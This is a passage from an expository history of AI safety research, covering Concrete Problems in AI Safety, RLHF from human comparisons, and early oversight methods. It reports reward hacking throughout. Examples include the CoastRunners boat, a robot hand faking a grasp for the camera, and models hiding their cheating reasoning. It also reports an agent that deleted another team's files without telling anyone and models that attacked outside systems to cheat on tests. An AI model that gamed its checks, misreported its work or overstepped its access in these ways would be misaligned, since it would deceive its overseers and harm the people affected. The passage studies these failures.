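Another idea was to penalise the robot for being in a position to cause a lot of change, such as when it carries a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. One measure from information theory, called empowerment, is the most information that an agent's choice of actions can carry about its future state. But empowerment measures precision of control rather than the size of the effect. A button that cuts off power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not. If somebody writes down everything an agent does, the agent has maximum empowerment, even if it changes nothing else.

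Safe exploration already had a large literature. A learner has to try some actions without knowing what they will do. The worst result in a video game is a lost life, but a robot helicopter can crash. Developers dealt with this by programming an escape manoeuvre for whenever the helicopter got too close to the ground. That works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, so it is much less promising for a system that runs a power grid. The alternatives included exploring in a simulator, learning from expert demonstrations, and exploring freely only where the system can recover from any mistake.

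Amodei had encountered distributional shift in his own work. In an August 2016 interview with the risk researcher Seth Baum (Conn's *Transcript*, 2016), he described speech recognisers that did very well on clear American speech but terribly on accents or background noise. He also mentioned Google's photo software, which had labelled Black people as gorillas, and partly blamed training pictures that mostly showed white people. He wanted such a system to detect when an input was unlike its training data and respond cautiously.

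One standard correction gives more weight to the training examples that resemble the new conditions. If *x* is a recording and *y* its correct transcript, the method assumes that the relation between them stays the same, so that *p*₀(*y*|*x*) = *p*\*(*y*|*x*), where *p*₀ describes the training data and *p*\* the data in use. It then weights each training example by *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*). Suppose 10 of 1,000 training recordings are noisy, but half of the recordings in use are. Each noisy example gets a weight of 50 and each clear one about 0.5. The 10 noisy recordings then count for as much as the other 990, so one odd recording among them can distort the whole estimate. Amodei and colleagues were more worried about the assumption, because nobody can test it without labelled data from the new conditions, and the system can therefore fail without warning.

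### Reward hacking

Amodei and colleagues thought that reward hacking had general causes, rather than coming only from designers' careless mistakes. One cause is that an agent sees only part of its surroundings. If a cleaning robot's reward depends on how much mess it sees, it can earn as much by closing its eyes as by cleaning. Another is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A robot that cleans well uses a lot of bleach, but one rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain.

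Complicated programs also have more bugs for an agent to exploit. A neural network that supplies the reward may give high scores to strange inputs that no person would approve of. The reward also always has a physical form, in a sensor or a circuit, which a sufficiently capable agent could tamper with. Amodei and colleagues considered this tampering especially hard to prevent. They were particularly concerned about cases where a person supplies the reward, since the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

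The best-known example came six months later in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), where Amodei and Jack Clark describe an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. People understand the aim as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course. Clark and Amodei had assumed the score would reflect the aim well enough.

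The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than was possible by completing the course normally.

DeepMind (2020) explains this as a fault in reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal. Shaping can change which strategy is best unless the rewards are "potential-based". Leaving aside the discount on later rewards, this means the designer assigns a value to every position and rewards the agent only for the change in value when it moves. A boat that goes from a position worth 3 to one worth 5 gets 2, and loses 2 if it goes back. A full circle therefore always adds up to zero, whereas the CoastRunners targets gave rewards again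 on every lap.

This would fix the boat race, where everyone agrees what finishing means, but it would not help with a goal that the designer cannot write down. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) contains a more general and discouraging result. A stated reward is called unhackable if a policy that scores higher on it never does worse on the true reward. If the agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random, a stated reward can be unhackable only if the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

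Suppose an office has ten messes, the true reward is one point for each mess the robot cleans, and the stated reward is one point for each mess no longer visible. A robot that cleans five and ignores the rest gets 5 on both. A robot that cleans four and hides six gets 10 on the stated reward but 4 on the true one. The theorem proves that some such pair of policies always exists, except that some imperfect rewards are safe when the agent can choose only from a limited set of policies. It does not prove that training will find the bad policy.

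Amodei and colleagues suggested about ten partial defences, such as capping the reward, combining several rewards, or isolating the agent from the code that computes its score. A more ambitious defence was to make the reward itself an agent that searches for situations the original agent rates highly and a person rates badly. They also proposed trip wires, which are loopholes that the designer deliberately leaves open and monitors, so that the system stops as soon as an agent uses one. They admitted that a capable enough agent might recognise a trip wire, avoid it, and do something less obvious.

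Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough to stop the boat from going in circles, since nobody watching would have approved.

### Scalable oversight

However, giving feedback takes a lot of people's time. The cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep phones, and it could always get this right by asking everyone in the building about every object. Amodei told Baum that nobody could sell such a robot. Guessing is also difficult, because a concert ticket is valuable the day before the concert and rubbish the day after.

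Ideally, the designer would train the robot on how happy the user would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours. Doing this for each of thousands of attempts would take too long, so training has to rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether the floor has visible dirt. A robot trained on these signals could cause side effects or hack its reward in ways that a careful inspection would catch.

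Amodei and colleagues proposed studying this as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, an idea they took largely from an informal essay by one of them. It works like ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes (complete attempts at the task), though it is still judged on all of them. In one version, the agent sees the rewards for a random selection of episodes. In the version they found most interesting, the agent chooses which rewards to see and tries to learn as much as possible from few requests.

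Suppose the robot makes 1,000 attempts and sees its reward on 100. The obvious approach is to run a normal learning algorithm on those 100 and throw the other 900 away, which makes learning very slow. The aim is to learn almost as quickly as if all 1,000 had a reward attached. Amodei and colleagues described several ways to do this:

- Train a second model on the 100 known rewards to predict the reward from what happened, then use its predictions on the other 900, giving them less weight where the model is unsure.
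- Let the agent pick out striking events and ask for the reward attached to them, so that the predictor improves faster.
- Use the 900 to learn how the world responds to the robot's actions, which requires no rewards at all.

The robot might learn in this way that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" is a good predictor of the result of a detailed inspection, and later that visible dirt predicts the user's answer. Amodei and colleagues hoped that this would also encourage the robot to be open. If it sweeps dirt under a rug, the user's pleased face becomes a worse guide to the real reward, and the robot loses an easily obtained source of information.

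Semi-supervised learning can help only if the inspection finds the dirt. It lets a system learn more from a small number of good judgments, but it cannot correct a judge who would still be wrong after several hours, like the user who cannot tell the best plans of Christiano's party planner from its attractive bad ones. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" assumed that somebody could evaluate the true objective with enough time and effort. Christiano and others later worked on the harder case with iterated amplification and debate.

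"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes starting with a very small experiment, in which an agent learns to balance a pole on a moving cart while seeing its reward on a random 10% of episodes. The paper predicts that this will work. The next experiments use Atari games, which show the score on the screen. An agent that receives a few direct rewards could learn that the displayed number tracks them, and from then on read the number instead.

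The game can also be used to study other failures. The experimenter can let the agent change the displayed score without changing the real one, which gives the agent a proxy it can corrupt. In other versions, the agent may have to pause the game to see its score, or learn that certain sounds usually go with points. If the score is hidden altogether, the agent could ask how many points it got on the frame where an enemy ship blew up, and then how many it got for a bigger ship. If the agent needed few enough answers, a person could supply the rewards directly for a task that has no score, such as robot locomotion. The 2017 preference experiments did something close to this.

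Another proposal was hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top-level agent breaks a task into parts and rewards sub-agents for doing them. Amodei and colleagues noted in a footnote that the sub-agents might not serve the top-level agent's real goals, much as the top-level agent might not serve the person's. Later methods that use AI to help supervise AI have the same problem.

### Why they left out superintelligence

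Amodei and colleagues gave three reasons to expect more accidents. First, reinforcement learning was becoming more useful, and it ties a system much more closely to its environment than classifying images does. Second, agents and environments were getting more complex, which creates more opportunities for side effects and lets an agent hack its reward in dangerous ways. Third, systems were becoming more autonomous. A speech recogniser only gives its user a transcript, but a program that controls an industrial process can do damage before anyone corrects it.

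"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not include growth in compute among its three trends. Amodei already had some faith in scaling, and wrote his memo on it within about two years, but the paper's argument does not depend on scaling. A reader who thought human-level AI was a century away could accept all three trends. Several of the paper's authors are now famous for expecting a lot from scaling, but the list is poor evidence that they already did in 2016.

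*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also deliberately set superintelligence aside. It said that people could discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios, which tend to make the discussion speculative and imprecise. Olah (2016) made the same complaint in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, which announced the paper on Google's research blog. He wanted to ground the subject in real machine-learning research. Amodei told Baum that his disagreement with people who worried about the long term was mostly tactical. He thought the extreme scenarios might happen and was glad that someone was thinking about them, but he preferred problems that researchers could already test on existing systems.

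The other reason for writing the paper was to win over colleagues. In the founders' conversation that Anthropic published, Amodei says that he started the paper partly to put off another project, and that Olah knows the story. The next speaker, who is therefore almost certainly Olah, calls the paper "almost a kind of political project". Amodei and his collaborators collected problems that people already found reasonable, many of them from existing literature, and looked for credible co-authors at several institutions. The conversations with 20 colleagues at Google Brain were part of the same effort. The speaker now says that these were "not really the right problems", but still considers the paper important for building a consensus that AI safety was a real subject.

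The paper's focus on concrete problems seems to have worked, at least for a while. At that summer's White House symposia on AI, Conn had watched one researcher after another insist on discussing only short-term issues. Two months after publication, Amodei reported that the reaction had been better than he expected. He was not a neutral source, but he could point to Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries about AI, who had praised the paper in the press. Amodei thought people like Etzioni had been put off by vagueness, since nobody could say how to work on the problem.

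### MIRI's list for machine learning

MIRI's second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, appeared the following month. Its lead author, Jessica Taylor, had given Amodei and colleagues comments on their paper. About half of the agenda's eight topics closely resemble problems in *Concrete Problems*. These include measuring a system's impact, helping a learner notice when its training data don't settle a question, and specifying goals that refer to the world rather than to the system's sensors.

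Amodei and colleagues asked how to oversee a system with few evaluations. MIRI's topic of "informed oversight" concerns an evaluator who examines the work but still misses information the system has, such as the fact that it copied a supposedly original story. Debate and amplification later addressed a problem closer to MIRI's.

MIRI also included two topics that have no separate heading in "Concrete Problems". One was "mild optimisation", or getting a system to pursue a goal without pushing it to extremes. The other was how to remove a system's incentives to deceive its operators or resist being switched off, since either could help it achieve almost any goal. MIRI had no section on safe exploration, perhaps the most practical of the five problems in "Concrete Problems". It chose problems based on what a much more capable system might do, and such a system would presumably already know the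 danger of putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.

### Accidents in more capable systems

A critic with MIRI's concerns could say that a list of near-term accidents misses what makes very capable systems dangerous. When a robot hides a mess, somebody eventually finds it and changes the reward. This correction fails if the system understands that people are testing it, or can prevent them from changing anything. Amodei and colleagues accepted part of this, writing that designers could usually correct the reward hacking of 2016 by trial and error, but that it might become more serious in agents that act over longer periods. But Amodei told Baum that the extreme scenarios are mostly the same problems, especially reward hacking and side effects, in a system more powerful than people. Working on the small versions should therefore teach researchers something about the large ones.

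He was right that reward hacking would last. NIST, the US standards agency, describes developers running into it as they turned to reinforcement learning, the first of the paper's three trends, to train language models on complex tasks such as programming. Rogero's survey for MIRI, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), traces it from the boat race to July 2026. That month, OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently in an attempt to cheat on a test.

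The same survey also supports the critics, because the simple remedies have not kept up with the models. In 2025 the evaluation group METR gave a model a task on which it hacked the reward in 80% of attempts. The rate was still 80% when METR asked it not to cheat, and 95% when METR asked it to use only methods the designer probably intended. The differences may be noise, but the instructions clearly did not solve the problem. Developers can monitor the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but if they also penalise the model for reasoning about cheating, it can learn to cheat without mentioning it. Anthropic found that a model that learned to hack its rewards also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

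It is less clear that more capable models cheat more often, and Rogero found studies for and against this. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 leading models tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or altering the code that checks the answer. According to Rogero, the results varied widely between models, and some that behaved well on the standard tasks cheated on harder versions.

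The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model cheated at least some of the time in its cybersecurity tests, with no clear trend by capability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1%. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* concludes that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, not just on how capable it is.

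The newest results fit that explanation. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published tests of how often AI agents cheat, using 25 scenarios in 11 environments and running each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in shared file storage. It deleted 9,100 megabytes of files that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

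OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models available, had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 0.8%. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. Such large differences between models of the same year suggest that developers can greatly reduce reward hacking if they try, which is encouraging for the empirical approach of 2016.

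Gray Swan still wants the rate very close to zero, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent that met 100 of them daily would cheat on most days. Someone also has to detect the cheating. When AISI asked models about their own cheating, they said it was wrong less than half the time, and often they had written down no reasoning about it. AISI relies on a second AI model and human reviewers to find the cases. It treats its figures as a minimum and warns that these checks may work less well on more capable models.

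## Learning a reward from human comparisons (2017)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, published in June 2017, describes a way to train an agent without writing a reward function. Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown at OpenAI wrote it with Leike, Legg and Miljan Martic at DeepMind. A person watches pairs of short video clips of the agent and says which is better. A neural network learns to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. The researchers tried this on video games and simulated robots. The method later became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

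"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" applied two suggestions from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which were to train a second model to fill in missing rewards and to have people supply the reward for tasks that have no score.

Amodei told jefftk that an intelligent system has to predict its surroundings, act on the predictions, and have complex goals. He said researchers had put most of their effort into prediction and action, and he wanted work on goals to catch up before AI became very capable.

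He gave Wiblin the example of a personal assistant, which has to make the user's life easier without passing private information to the user's boss, and has to meet many similar conditions. A programmer who tries to write them all down will probably make a mistake, but a simple program will leave most of them out.

### Why the researchers chose comparisons

Christiano and his co-authors wanted to train systems on tasks that people cannot perform but can recognise when done correctly. The obvious alternative, learning from demonstrations, needs someone who can perform the task, whether the system copies the demonstrations or infers a reward from them (inverse reinforcement learning). Nobody can steer a robot with many joints and a non-human body well enough to demonstrate a backflip, but anyone can see whether it did one.

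Demonstrations also leave out much of what a learner needs to know. Christiano had earlier imagined an expert who always builds a block tower quickly and well. Watching this expert doesn't show whether a slow, stable tower is better than a quick, wobbly one. A clumsy learner needs to know this because it cannot build the way the expert does. When a person compares the learner's own attempts, the comparisons cover situations the learner actually gets into.

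People could also watch each attempt and give it a score. In Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons*, Christiano explains why he found this hard to imagine. The right score for an action depends on what else the system could have done, and a judge often has no sense of how good one option is in isolation. Early in training, all the attempts are bad, and a judge who gives them all nearly zero tells the learner nothing about which to build on. Later, the scores have to be sensitive enough to reward small improvements and consistent enough that 0.61 means the same thing from one day to the next. Asking which of two attempts is better avoids most of these problems.

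A person's comparisons may not fit into one ranking. For example, they might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Christiano suggested treating the comparisons as payoffs in a two-player game and looking for a mixture of actions that no alternative reliably beats. The 2017 algorithm is simpler. It assumes that a single hidden score underlies the person's choices, so it cannot represent circular preferences, but it produces an ordinary reward that any reinforcement learning algorithm can use.

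### Three processes at once

A person could in principle reward the agent directly, by watching everything it does. But reinforcement learning on these tasks takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is far too much to watch. The algorithm therefore maintains a policy and a reward model, both neural networks, and runs three processes at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulator. The reward model gives each step a predicted reward, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total.
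2. The system selects pairs of clips from this behaviour and sends them to a person, who answers that the left one is better, that the right one is better, that they are equally good, or "can't tell".
3. Training adjusts the reward model to fit the answers collected so far.

The processes run asynchronously, so the reward keeps changing while the policy learns to maximise it. Christiano and colleagues chose reinforcement learning algorithms that cope reasonably well with a changing reward.

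The clips lasted between one and two seconds. The instructions told people to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw, ignoring how the agent had got there. So people did not need to think ahead. The reinforcement learning algorithm handled that by looking for behaviour that earned a high total predicted reward over time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), agents trained this way learned to value oxygen in the submarine game Seaquest and to recover from crashes in the driving game Enduro.

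The reward model is an ensemble, usually of three networks. Each trains on its own random resampling of the answers, so their outputs tend to be similar for familiar behaviour and different for unfamiliar behaviour. The system rescales these outputs to a common range and averages them to get the reward.

The system also uses the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show the person. It draws ten times as many pairs as it will show, has each network predict which clip the person would choose, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the three networks put the chance that the person chooses the left clip at 90%, 88% and 85%, the answer would probably add little. If they put it at 90%, 50% and 15%, at least one of them must be badly wrong, so the system shows the person that pair.

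The questions are frequent at first and then become rarer. In the robot experiments, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained policy moving at random. After that, the rate of questions fell in proportion to 2/(*T* + 2), where *T* is the number of steps so far in millions, so it was down to half after two million steps and a quarter after six million. This schedule gives the policy a usable reward early on but saves some questions for the new behaviour that appears as the policy improves.

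### The preference formula and the loss

The reward model outputs a number for each step, but the person judges whole clips. To connect the two, the algorithm adds up the predicted rewards in each clip. If the sums are *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is:

*P*(1 preferred) = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn pairwise choices into scores. The difference between two clips' rewards gives the probability that a person prefers one to the other, much as the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

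Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 in the first clip and 1 in the second. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the predicted probability that the human prefers the first clip is 7.39/10.11, or 73%. Only the difference between the sums matters, so sums of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. The comparisons therefore cannot determine where zero lies on the scale. The system shifts the rewards to average zero and gives them a fixed spread before using them to train the policy.

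Training the reward model means finding parameters that make the person's actual answers as probable as possible. The loss to minimise is a sum over all the comparisons:

loss = −Σ [ *μ*₁ log *P*(1 preferred) + *μ*₂ log *P*(2 preferred) ]

If the person chose clip 1, *μ*₁ is 1 and *μ*₂ is 0. For a tie, both are 0.5. The system discards pairs that the person could not compare.

In the example, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the person prefers the first clip, as the model predicted, and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if they prefer the second. For a tie, the loss is 0.81. Each answer moves the two sums further apart or closer together, with a strength equal to the probability the model had given to the other answer, which is 0.73 when the person disagrees with the model and 0.27 when they agree.

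A single comparison doesn't show which moment in a clip was the good one, so the network has to learn this from many clips. If people keep preferring clips in which an enemy ship blows up, whatever else happens in them, the simplest way to fit their answers is to assign a high reward to the explosion.

People sometimes press the wrong key, even when the answer is obvious. The formula does not allow for this, because its predicted chance of a "wrong" answer shrinks towards zero as the difference in reward grows. The algorithm therefore assumes that 10% of answers are random, with each clip equally likely to be chosen. The 73% prediction becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 71%, and the loss becomes 0.35 if the person agrees and 1.23 if not.

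That makes little difference to a close comparison, but a lot to a lopsided one:

| Difference in summed reward | Predicted preference, plain formula | With 10% random answers | Loss if the person picks the other clip, plain formula | With 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 71% | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.4% | 5.01 | 2.88 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 95.0% | 10.00 | 3.00 |

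Under the plain formula, one accidental wrong answer on the pair with the largest difference would add as much to the loss as 32 correct answers on the pair with a difference of one. Training would then reduce the differences between all the rewards to avoid such large losses. With the allowance, no single answer can add more than 3 to the loss.

### Eight simulated robots

The first experiments used tasks that already had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure how well it did. The eight robotics tasks, all in a physics simulator, included a one-legged hopper, a four-legged "ant", an arm that reaches for a dot, and a pendulum on a cart.

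On each task, a person compared 700 pairs of clips. In other runs, a program compared 350, 700 or 1,400 pairs and always chose the clip with the higher true reward. The researchers also trained agents on the true reward in the usual way.

The researchers tried to stop the agent from learning the goal from anything except the comparisons. Normally an episode ends when the robot falls over, and this alone can teach an agent that falling is bad. They made every episode the same length and replaced the early ending with a penalty in the hidden reward. In the Atari games, they covered the score with a black rectangle.

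With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, although their training was less stable. With 1,400 comparisons from the program, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this is because the reward model rewards behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, so the agent gets useful feedback sooner.

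Human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, depending on the task. On the ant task, however, human answers worked better. People were told to prefer an ant that was standing upright, and this guided the learning better than the official reward's bonus for staying upright.

These results are a bit less impressive than they look. The researchers averaged five runs for the program's answers but did only one run per task with human answers, so small differences between the two may be luck. One author answered the questions on two of the eight tasks. Contractors answered the rest, following instructions that came close to stating the reward in words. For the hopper, they were told to prefer the robot whose centre moved further to the right and to break ties by its height. So the experiment shows that several hundred human comparisons can convey a known reward,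 but it provides little evidence about goals that nobody can put into words.

### Seven Atari games

The games were harder because the reward model had to work from the pixels on the screen. People answered 5,500 comparisons per game, after playing it for five minutes to get familiar with it.

On BeamRider and Pong, agents that learned from only 3,300 of the program's answers matched or came close to those trained on the real score. On Seaquest and Qbert they came close more slowly, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but did not match it. In most games, 5,500 human answers were about as useful as 3,300 answers from the program, which is 40% fewer. The researchers thought the human answers might have been less useful because of mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, or contractors working at uneven hours, which left some stages of training with too few answers.

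Human feedback worked best in Enduro, where the player has to overtake other cars. An agent that drives at random almost never passes one, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. People gave the agent they were training credit for any progress towards passing a car, and it outperformed an agent trained on the real score with the same type of algorithm.

The method did worst on Qbert. With human answers, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) are blunter than the paper, saying that the method failed completely on "a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout".

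### The backflip

The method was meant to teach behaviour for which no reward function exists. The researchers tried three examples and made all the comparisons themselves.

The best-known example is the backflip learned by a simulated robot called the hopper. From about 900 comparisons, it learned to flip, land upright and repeat. The comparisons took one person less than an hour, during which the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. With 800 comparisons, a two-legged robot called the half-cheetah learned to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, an agent in the driving game Enduro learned to stay level with other cars rather than pass them, although changes in the background scenery confused it.

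The OpenAI researchers also wrote a reward function for the backflip by hand. It multiplies a measure of backward roll by a factor that increases with the robot's height, the work done by its joints and its backward movement. Writing it took two hours, and the resulting flip was "a lot less elegant".

The comparison slightly favours human feedback. Giving feedback took an hour and writing a reward by hand took two, but the hand-written reward also worked. A backflip is therefore a poor example of a goal that programmers cannot specify. The researchers also had no numerical measure of how good a flip was, so their evidence is the videos, which are at least easy to judge.

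### Taking the algorithm apart

The researchers then removed one part of the algorithm at a time, using the program's answers so that human inconsistency would not affect the results.

Choosing questions by disagreement was the least successful part. On some tasks, the agent performed worse than it did when the pairs were chosen at random. The networks' predictions may differ on a clip merely because it is strange, and a human's answer about that clip may not help the policy. The researchers called their rule a crude approximation and said that, ideally, the system would choose the question expected to be most valuable.

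Clips worked much better than single frames, which would have required significantly more comparisons for the same result. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. People also needed a moment to understand what they were looking at, even in a short clip. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this initial moment no longer took up most of the time spent on a comparison.

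The researchers also tested scores against comparisons by training the reward model to predict each clip's true total reward. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because reward sizes varied so much that exact totals were hard to predict. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than a plus or a minus, neither method was consistently better. The reasons for using comparisons therefore have to do partly with how people think and partly with the mathematics of the task.

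The most important result came from collecting all the human comparisons at the start. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score. It repeated the same rally, apparently forever.

Leike and colleagues explain that this happens because the policy, as it improves, reaches situations that nobody has judged. The reward model has to extrapolate to these situations. Some of its predictions are too high, and the policy moves towards those. In Pong, the early answers had trained the model to penalise missing the ball, but apparently contained too little about winning points, so an endless rally, which has no misses, could still get a high reward.

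This is reward hacking again, with a learned reward in place of a hand-written one. The remedy is to keep asking the person for comparisons during training. Once the person sees a pointless rally next to a clip in which the agent scores, a few answers are enough to correct the reward model. Amodei told Wiblin that a small error in a reward can lead to a big and unexpected change in behaviour, as it did in the boat race. Continued comparisons show the person what the current reward leads to, so they can object before the agent has gone far in the wrong direction.

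### Why they expected it to scale

Christiano mainly wanted to show that training AI on human judgments was affordable. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a 2023 retrospective, he recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human evaluations was impractical, so they were not interested in its deeper problems. He considered using only answers from a program, which would have been enough to show that the number of questions was manageable. Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that using real people would be more convincing.

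People took three to five seconds over an average comparison, so the counts translate into time like this:

| Task | Comparisons | Human time at 3–5 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Each simulated robot | 700 | 35–58 minutes |
| Half-cheetah on one leg | 800 | 40–67 minutes |
| Hopper's backflip | 900 | 45–75 minutes |
| Driving level with other cars | 1,300 | 65–108 minutes |
| Each Atari game | 5,500 | 4.6–7.6 hours |

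The actual times were towards the lower end. The backflip took less than an hour, and Christiano and colleagues report that no experiment needed more than five hours.

An Atari agent trained for 50 million steps, or over 900 hours of play at 15 steps a second. The 5,500 pairs of clips contain 275,000 steps, about 0.55% of the total, which agrees with the paper's claim that people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. (The version that Christiano and colleagues presented at NIPS in 2017 gives about 0.1%.) The computing for one game cost about $25, and five hours of labour at the US minimum wage cost about $36. Since the computing cost nearly as much as the labour, the researchers concluded that there was little to gain from reducing the number of questions further.

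That conclusion depends on each comparison taking a few seconds. If a person needed an hour to compare two business plans, 5,500 comparisons would take nearly three years of full-time work. Leike and colleagues thought the number of comparisons would have to fall for real problems. In The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), Amodei said the results were limited to very simple environments. He suggested getting more information from each answer by letting people explain themselves in words or point to the part of the screen that showed good behaviour.

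There was also reason to think the method would work with stronger agents. An agent that imitates people inherits their limits, like the car that copied a driver's slow reactions. An agent that learns from comparisons can become better than its judge at the task, because the judge only has to recognise a better result. Leike and colleagues report that an agent trained this way reached a superhuman level in Enduro. The method also works with any reinforcement learning algorithm, so it benefits as those algorithms improve. The long-term aim stated in the paper was to make learning from human preferences no harder than learning from a programmed reward. This is Christiano's requirement that a safe system should be able to compete, applied to one part of the problem.

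Amodei told Wiblin that some colleagues at OpenAI recognised the paper as safety work, while others thought it was ordinary machine learning and could not see what it had to do with human-level AI.

Christiano answers them in his retrospective, along with people who preferred to begin with theory. He argues that much of the earlier work on alignment dealt with problems that learning from human judgments would solve anyway, as long as it did not need an impossible number of them. That work did not address the important ways the method would fail. It therefore made sense to find out first whether the simple method was practical, and then to study its flaws. The argument is good, though 5,500 questions about Pong could only begin to show whether the method was practical.

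Developers still train leading models partly on human preferences. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human preferences among the data for the later stages of training, along with examples of how to follow instructions and data for reinforcement learning. Google's description of its training data had not changed on this point by July 2026. When a computer can check the result, as with many problems in mathematics and programming, developers can use the check as the reward instead of a model of what people prefer. Preferences remain useful for qualities such as tone and helpfulness, which have no such test.

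### What the judge cannot see

In one experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object while a person judged it through a single camera. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to grasp the object without touching it. The judge approved, and the algorithm then worked as designed. The reward model learned to predict the approval, and the policy got better at getting it.

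OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. This worked because the researchers had noticed the trick and understood it. More comparisons of the same kind would have made things worse, since people would have kept rewarding the illusion. The illusion differed from the Pong rallies, which any judge would have rejected on sight.

The robotics tasks offered a less obvious example of what human judges can miss. Their official rewards included a penalty for using too much force at the joints, which the researchers removed because people cannot see force in a video. In a real robot, such a penalty might protect the motors. Without it, a robot that wore out its joints could still win every comparison. Qbert may be another case. The agent got near the normal level when a program compared the clips but failed when people did, probably because of what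 people could make out in the clips.

The authors understood this limit from the start. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the algorithm is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look correct". Amodei described the paper to Wiblin as "just one little bit of progress", and named AI systems that trick people as one of the remaining problems.

The method fails Christiano's own test of scalability for the same reason the reward button does. The score predicts what a person would approve of after a brief look. For a backflip, looking good is nearly the same as being good, but a capable enough party planner could still find plans that only look good. A larger reward model does not help, because it only predicts the person's approval more accurately, including when that approval is mistaken.

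In the retrospective, Christiano says he already had two difficulties in mind in 2015. One is that the consequences of an action are hard to evaluate. The other is the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it has the chance to do serious harm, and then does it too quickly for anyone to detect or correct. People comparing clips from training would not see this coming, since all the clips look fine. He did not know whether these difficulties would become fatal before or after AI had transformed society.

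Some critics in the safety community drew the harsher conclusion that the method hides problems, because it trains models not to do things that look bad and leaves the things that are bad but look fine. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without the method, and can also use a deliberately weak judge and have a stronger one check the results, which gives them realistic examples of a system misleading its overseer. The gripper example supports him. It was harmless and easy to produce, and it showed a failure that until then people had mostly discussed in theory. But it was useful only because someone could look at the scene from another angle, and the critics were worried about cases where nobody can make such a check.

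Christiano and his colleagues had always planned to follow this work with more ambitious methods, in which AI would help the human judge. Those methods also involved learning from expensive human feedback, so the researchers needed to get the simple method working first. Christiano later told 80,000 Hours that AI assistants would help the person make good decisions, and that the person's own part would become "kind of minimal" as training went on, with several copies of the current AI together overseeing the training of the next.

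## Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling (2018)

A person can pick the better of two short clips only if it looks better. Two designs for a city's transit system are much harder to compare, because first impressions may be badly wrong and it would take about ten years to find out how well a design had worked. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) suggested that a person could answer such questions with help from copies of the model in training, a method they called iterated amplification. A month later, DeepMind researchers proposed recursive reward modelling, in which trained models help a person judge the work of a more capable one.

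### How amplification works

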